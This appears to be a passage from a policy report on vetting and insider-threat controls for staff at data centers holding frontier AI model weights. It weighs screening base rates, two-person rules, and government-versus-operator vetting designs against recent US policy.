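Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, and five of them are bad actors. It runs a screen that flags 80 percent of bad actors and 5 percent of everyone else. The screen flags four of the five bad actors (5 × 0.8) and misses the fifth. It also flags about 500 other people (9,995 × 0.05), so fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags is a bad actor.

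The result depends on the assumptions, but changing them one at a time doesn't rescue the screen.

| Change | Culprits flagged | Innocent people flagged | Culprits as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 50 bad actors instead of five | 40 | 498 | 7.4% |
| False alarms for 1% of innocent staff | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| False alarms for 20% of innocent staff | 4 | 1,999 | 0.2% |
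| A second, independent screen of those flagged | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |

The last row is the best, but it is optimistic because two screens are seldom independent. For example, a messy divorce can damage someone's credit and their mood at work in the same month. The second screen also lets more culprits through.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the 150 spies they studied, the same share as in the example, had shown at least one behavior or condition that concerns clearance adjudicators, such as heavy drinking, debts or relatives abroad. They warned that these signs can't predict espionage by themselves, because many loyal people show them too. Nobody knows the exact share among loyal staff, but 5 percent looks low for such a broad list, and the row with 20 percent may be closer.

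The example's rate of five bad actors in 10,000 people may also be too high. The 83 convictions that Jaros and colleagues counted amount to two or three a year, in a workforce of millions. Convictions leave out people who were never caught, and model weights may attract more thieves than most military files. Even so, the true ratio of innocent people to culprits could easily be higher than in the example.

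#### What to do with a weak signal

A late loan payment, a divorce or a brother in Shanghai is a reason to ask someone questions, but not to refuse or remove them. The reviewing official can first confirm that the record belongs to the right person, next ask for an explanation, and then check whether the person has done anything odd on the site's systems. Most cases will end at the first or second step, after an hour or two of work.

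Some evidence, such as a proven lie about a foreign salary or a checkpoint copied to a private drive, is much stronger because innocent people hardly ever produce it. If such evidence turns up for one in 10,000 innocent people and half of the culprits, it would flag two or three of the five culprits and only one innocent person. An operator can act on evidence like that at once.

The response can also depend on the harm the person could do. The 5 percent screen would flag about one innocent person each time it was run on the illustrative site's 20 administrators. The operator could pause that person's access to the encryption keys for a week while they did other work on full pay. If the screen were run on all 160 privileged staff, it would flag about eight, and sending them home would leave shifts empty.

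Repeated screening flags more innocent staff. If the screen ran every year and each year's errors were independent, about 23 percent of innocent staff would be flagged at least once in five years, or about 36 people at the illustrative site. A rule that any flag ends a career would remove all of them.

Treating employees unfairly can also lead them to do the harm that vetting is meant to prevent. Revenge was a motive for 13 of the people in the Defense Department study, and a setback at work came before the crime in 20 cases. Jaros and colleagues recommended teaching managers who deliver bad news how to calm a conflict, and making sure fired employees lose both their badge and their login. An operator that suspends someone on a weak signal should tell them quickly when it clears them, and keep the episode out of any record it shares with other companies.

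### Limiting what any one person can do

Even a good program leaves the fifth culprit in the job, along with anyone who becomes a threat later, so the operator has to limit what either could do alone.

The best-known limit is requiring a second person to approve the release of a key. If the company hadn't screened anyone and paired its 10,000 staff at random, the chance that a culprit's partner was also a culprit would be only about one in 2,500. That chance rises if people choose their own partners. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 64 of the 150 spies worked in pairs or groups, and friends or relatives had recruited many of them.

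Other limits work even when no colleague is paying attention. The system can keep keys in hardware that no administrator can read, cap how much data leaves the storage network in a day, and block writes to unregistered drives. It can keep backups that no one person can delete, which would have made the loss at Opexus much less serious. It can also close all of an employee's accounts before a dismissal meeting starts.

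People also need to be checked as they leave. Of the 45 people whose methods Jaros and colleagues could establish, 24 carried the material out in a bag or under their clothes, and only ten sent it by email or fax. The researchers recommended random searches. At a data center, a guard could check bags for drives at the exit of the server hall. Drives are fairly easy to recognize, and a metal detector would help.

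These limits also let the operator treat staff more fairly. If no technician can obtain usable weights alone, the operator can keep one who has an old conviction or a worrying credit report while it investigates. The limits also protect the technician, because a foreign service has less reason to threaten the family of someone who can't deliver the model.

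## Dividing the work between government and operator

Even if an operator tightly limits each job, someone must decide who gets a badge. A license condition could require clearances for all privileged staff, operator-run vetting with access to FBI records, a split scheme, or a mix that depends on the job. Each design needs a law that Congress has not passed. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* notes that in June 2026 even federal review of AI models was voluntary, because no statute allowed mandatory review.

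### Four designs for a license condition

Requiring clearances for all privileged staff would put the government in charge of both the investigation and the judgment. Congress would have to create a category of vetting for people who never see classified information, as it did for people with access to nuclear material. If a cleared administrator stole model weights, the agency that approved her would have to explain its decision to Congress and its inspector general. The company would bear the loss, since federal law generally bars damages claims against the government over discretionary decisions such as granting a clearance. An honest engineer who was denied a clearance could appeal within the government but would have little chance in court.

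Operator-run vetting would follow the model used at nuclear plants. Congress would have to authorize a regulator to set the program's requirements and inspect it, and authorize the FBI to run fingerprint checks for it. The regulator could fine an operator for approving someone without the required checks, and anyone the operator refused could ask for a review. The regulator should fine operators only for skipping required checks, because even a careful operator will sometimes approve someone who later steals. If the regulator punishes operators for that, they will start refusing anyone with an unusual background.

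A split scheme in which the government returns only a recommendation would need a law that names the databases, tells agencies to search them for private employers, and provides an appeal. The Privacy Act lets agencies disclose an applicant's records with the applicant's written consent, but that consent doesn't oblige an intelligence agency to run the search.

The split scheme makes it easiest for each side to blame the other. Suppose the government reports no objection to an engineer who is later found to have hidden a foreign salary. The government can say its files held nothing, and the operator can say it relied on the government. To prevent this, the law could define "no objection" to mean only that the named databases held nothing of concern, leaving the operator responsible for the approval.

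A negative recommendation from the government is harder to handle. If it is binding, the government should answer for it and hear the appeal. If it is only advice, operators will still follow it almost every time, because managers won't want to explain later why they ignored a warning. An engineer who is refused may then find that neither side takes responsibility for the decision.

Under a split by job level, the government would vet the people with the most dangerous access and the operator would vet the others. This would require legal authority for both kinds of vetting and the regulator's approval of the list of jobs at each level. It would be clear who made the decision about any one person.

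### Who has proposed what

The SL5 draft calls its five-level framework the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether any private vetting could be enough against a leading state. Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority. Under present rules, classified contracts would cover few data-center staff. Sharing information comes close to the split scheme.

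The task force also wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Industry applicants wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, so applications filed on the day of the decision would finish about two months late. To have cleared staff in time, a company would have to apply before it decided to pursue SL5.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organizations, says the government could extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run a tailored investigation that borrows parts of the process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The agenda calls for a statute that sets out which companies must comply, how the government will enforce the rules, and how it will protect trade secrets that companies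 hand over.

Better government checks came tenth in the agenda's ranking by cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. The ranking is based on a small sample of opinion, from 14 workshop participants plus seven experts who judged how hard each idea would be to carry out.

The agenda's two main examples of infiltration and theft don't make a strong case for clearances. One is the North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at US companies. An operator could stop most of them by taking fingerprints and meeting each new hire in person. The other is the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, who began stealing them three years after Google hired him.

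The agreement between the agenda and the SL5 draft is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people contributed to both. Gekker and Omer Nevo, a co-founder of Irregular, worked on the agenda, and the SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from both of them. The agenda discloses that Irregular could profit from several of its recommendations, though it doesn't list vetting among them.

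A proposal in Just Security is the clearest version of the split scheme. Counterintelligence findings would stay with the government, and the level of vetting would depend on an employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models would have their foreign contacts examined more closely, and the few who could move raw weights would go through something close to a clearance investigation. The proposal concerns foreign employees of AI labs, but a data center could use the same arrangement for citizens.

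An earlier proposal suggests how a government could enforce such rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. He expects companies to need advice and support from intelligence agencies to defend themselves against a state.

Government vetting is not enough to eliminate the risk, so it may be wrong to reject private vetting for the same shortcoming. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. An intelligence agency's files help only if the agency already knows something about the applicant. The chance that it does is a good reason to search the files for everyone with dangerous access, but a weaker reason to have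 the government run the whole investigation.

### What came of the June 2026 memorandum

The government took a step toward the split scheme on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the heads of the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as joint security exercises, threat intelligence and better protection for data centers.

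Small Wars Journal (2026) lists vetting as one purpose of the partnerships. The memorandum's wording is looser, and agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. Agencies must also work within existing law and budgets, and the memorandum gives companies no enforceable rights.

The 120 days ended on October 3. As of early December, no agency or company appears to have announced any help with vetting. The memorandum has the NSA do its part through its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA says the center aims to counter vulnerabilities, build partnerships and promote good security practice, but does not mention vetting.

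The government may have begun providing some help without announcing it. The memorandum ordered a classified annex, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new process between the government and AI companies remained confidential. But an operator can't plan its hiring around this help until someone describes it.

No AI bill in Congress appears to require vetting either. The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but the safety framework it requires omits staff screening. Another House bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. GAO could at least use such an audit to find out how companies vet the people who handle the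 weights.

The security framework planned for the Defense Department's AI suppliers comes closest. The agenda cites section 1627 of the 2026 defense bill, which seems to correspond to section 1513 of the law Congress passed.

The six companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, all voluntary and none about vetting. They include hiring an outside auditor by December 31 and having minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027.

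### The objection to government control

A government that can reject a company's staff has power over the company. At the illustrative site, it could stop most work by withdrawing approval from 12 of the 20 administrators. A regulator that can suspend the site's license already has great power, but a suspension is public and courts can review it fairly closely. Courts defer much more to the government on clearances, and each decision concerns one person whose file stays secret.

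The clearance revocations of 2025 show that the danger is real. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. That spring, he ordered them to suspend clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. In August, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on AI.

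The most relevant case for a data-center operator is SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. In April 2025, Trump revoked the clearance of one of its executives, Chris Krebs, who had defended the security of the 2020 election as head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The same order suspended the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. An operator whose license required clearances for 160 people could not expect a similar order to have so little effect.

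Such pressure can also win concessions. The law firm Paul Weiss got the order against it lifted after agreeing to do $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. The order had threatened the firm's clearances and its clients' government contracts, so it is hard to tell how much the clearances mattered.

Giving the decisions to an independent office might not be enough protection. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, are reporting informally to a White House office. According to Just Security, officials had also suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order. The export letter to Anthropic then had much the same effect at that company.

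Supporters of government vetting can reply that the courts have set limits. Federal judges struck down all four orders that law firms challenged, including the parts on clearances, and the government appealed. In December 2025, another judge blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after the government skipped its usual individual review. These rulings are encouraging, but they took months. A data center can't run safely without administrators during a lawsuit, whereas a law firm can keep most of its lawyers working.

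A better answer is to write protections into the statute. It could require the agency to make an individual finding against each person, on grounds listed in the statute, and forbid action against a company's staff as a group. People already in their jobs could keep working, without access to the encryption keys, until an outside reviewer had heard their appeal. The agency could suspend them at once only if it showed the reviewer an urgent danger. The statute should also let courts check that the agency followed these rules, because judges might otherwise extend *Egan* to the new program.

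The agency could also block a company by never answering. A deadline would prevent this by letting the operator grant access based on its own checks if the agency had not replied within, for example, 45 days. But a foreign agent's file may take the longest to review, so automatic approval should not include access to the keys. Congress could also require yearly figures on refusals at each company, which would make a sudden jump at one of them easier to notice.

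### The objection to operator control

An operator vets people while trying to fill posts, and much of the harm from a bad choice falls on others. Gekker and colleagues see the same mismatch in top-level security generally.

Suppose that, judging from his file, an applicant for a hard-to-fill storage engineering job has a one in 2,000 chance of stealing the weights, and that a theft would do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but if only a fifth of it would fall on the company, the company's share is $100,000. If rejecting him would leave the job open long enough to cost the company $200,000, hiring him is the profitable choice, even though the total expected harm is more than twice the cost of the delay. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate such a probability precisely, but an honest manager could still make this choice.

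The union's records from nuclear plants show that operators sometimes act against their own staff. But utilities don't compete for reactor staff the way AI companies compete for engineers, and the records don't show how many doubtful applicants the plants let in.

A regulator can weaken the pressure to hire without taking over the vetting decisions. It can require the reviewing official to report to someone who isn't responsible for staffing or training schedules, and to record every request from a manager to reconsider a refusal. Inspectors can read the files of people the operator approved despite adverse information. They can also compare approval rates in months with many vacancies and months with few. If the official approved 97 percent of applicants during shortages and 90 percent at other times, the inspectors should ask why.

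Outside auditors help less than they seem to, because the operator pays them. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A vetting law could require the same reports on firms that audit vetting programs.

Moving the work to the government wouldn't end conflicts of interest either. USIS, a private firm that once did much of the government's background investigation work, wasn't filling its own posts, but it was paid for each case it finished, which gave it a reason to rush. The Justice Department alleged that USIS had passed off at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as finished between 2008 and 2012. In 2015, the firm and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them.

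Operators can also misuse their power to refuse access, for example by declaring an administrator untrustworthy because they reported a safety problem. The NRC forbids its licensees to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns, and a compute license should do the same. It should also let an outside reviewer hear any case in which a worker lost access soon after making a complaint.

### The four designs at the 400-person site

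All four designs cover the illustrative site's 160 privileged staff, and three of them treat all staff the same way. The fourth is a mix. In the version shown here, the government investigates only the 20 administrators, and the operator vets the 80 technicians and 60 security officers. If a fifth of each group leaves each year, the site needs 32 replacements a year, including four administrators.

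| Design | What goes to the government at the start | Assumed wait | Posts empty on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for all | 160 full cases | 243 days | 21.3 |
| Operator-run vetting | 160 sets of fingerprints | 30 days | 2.6 |
| Split scheme | 160 names to search and assess | 42 days | 3.7 |
| Mix by job level | 20 full cases, 140 sets of fingerprints | 243 days for administrators, 30 for others | 5.0 |

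The 30 days is still an assumption, and the 42 days comes from Australia's AusCheck, because no US agency runs a comparable check for private data centers. If a US agency's recommendation took as long as a clearance, the split scheme would lose its advantage.

Under current rules, requiring clearances for all privileged staff would exclude most of the site's roughly 15 noncitizens, while combining clearances with operator-run vetting would affect only about two administrators.

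The mix leaves few posts empty overall, but more than half of the vacancies would be among the administrators, whom the site can least spare. The result also depends heavily on which posts the regulator requires the government to vet. If it adopted the SL5 draft's rule for Red Zones, the 80 technicians would need government vetting too, and the site would send 100 full cases to the government and have about 14 empty posts.

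Combining the last two designs would work better than either alone. The government would search its records on all 160 people and fully investigate only the 20 administrators. A new administrator could start ordinary work once the records search and the operator's own checks were complete, but would not get access to the keys until the investigation ended. With the assumed waits, the site would have about four empty posts at any time, and about two of its administrators would be working without access to the keys. The site would need enough fully vetted administrators on each shift to cover for them.
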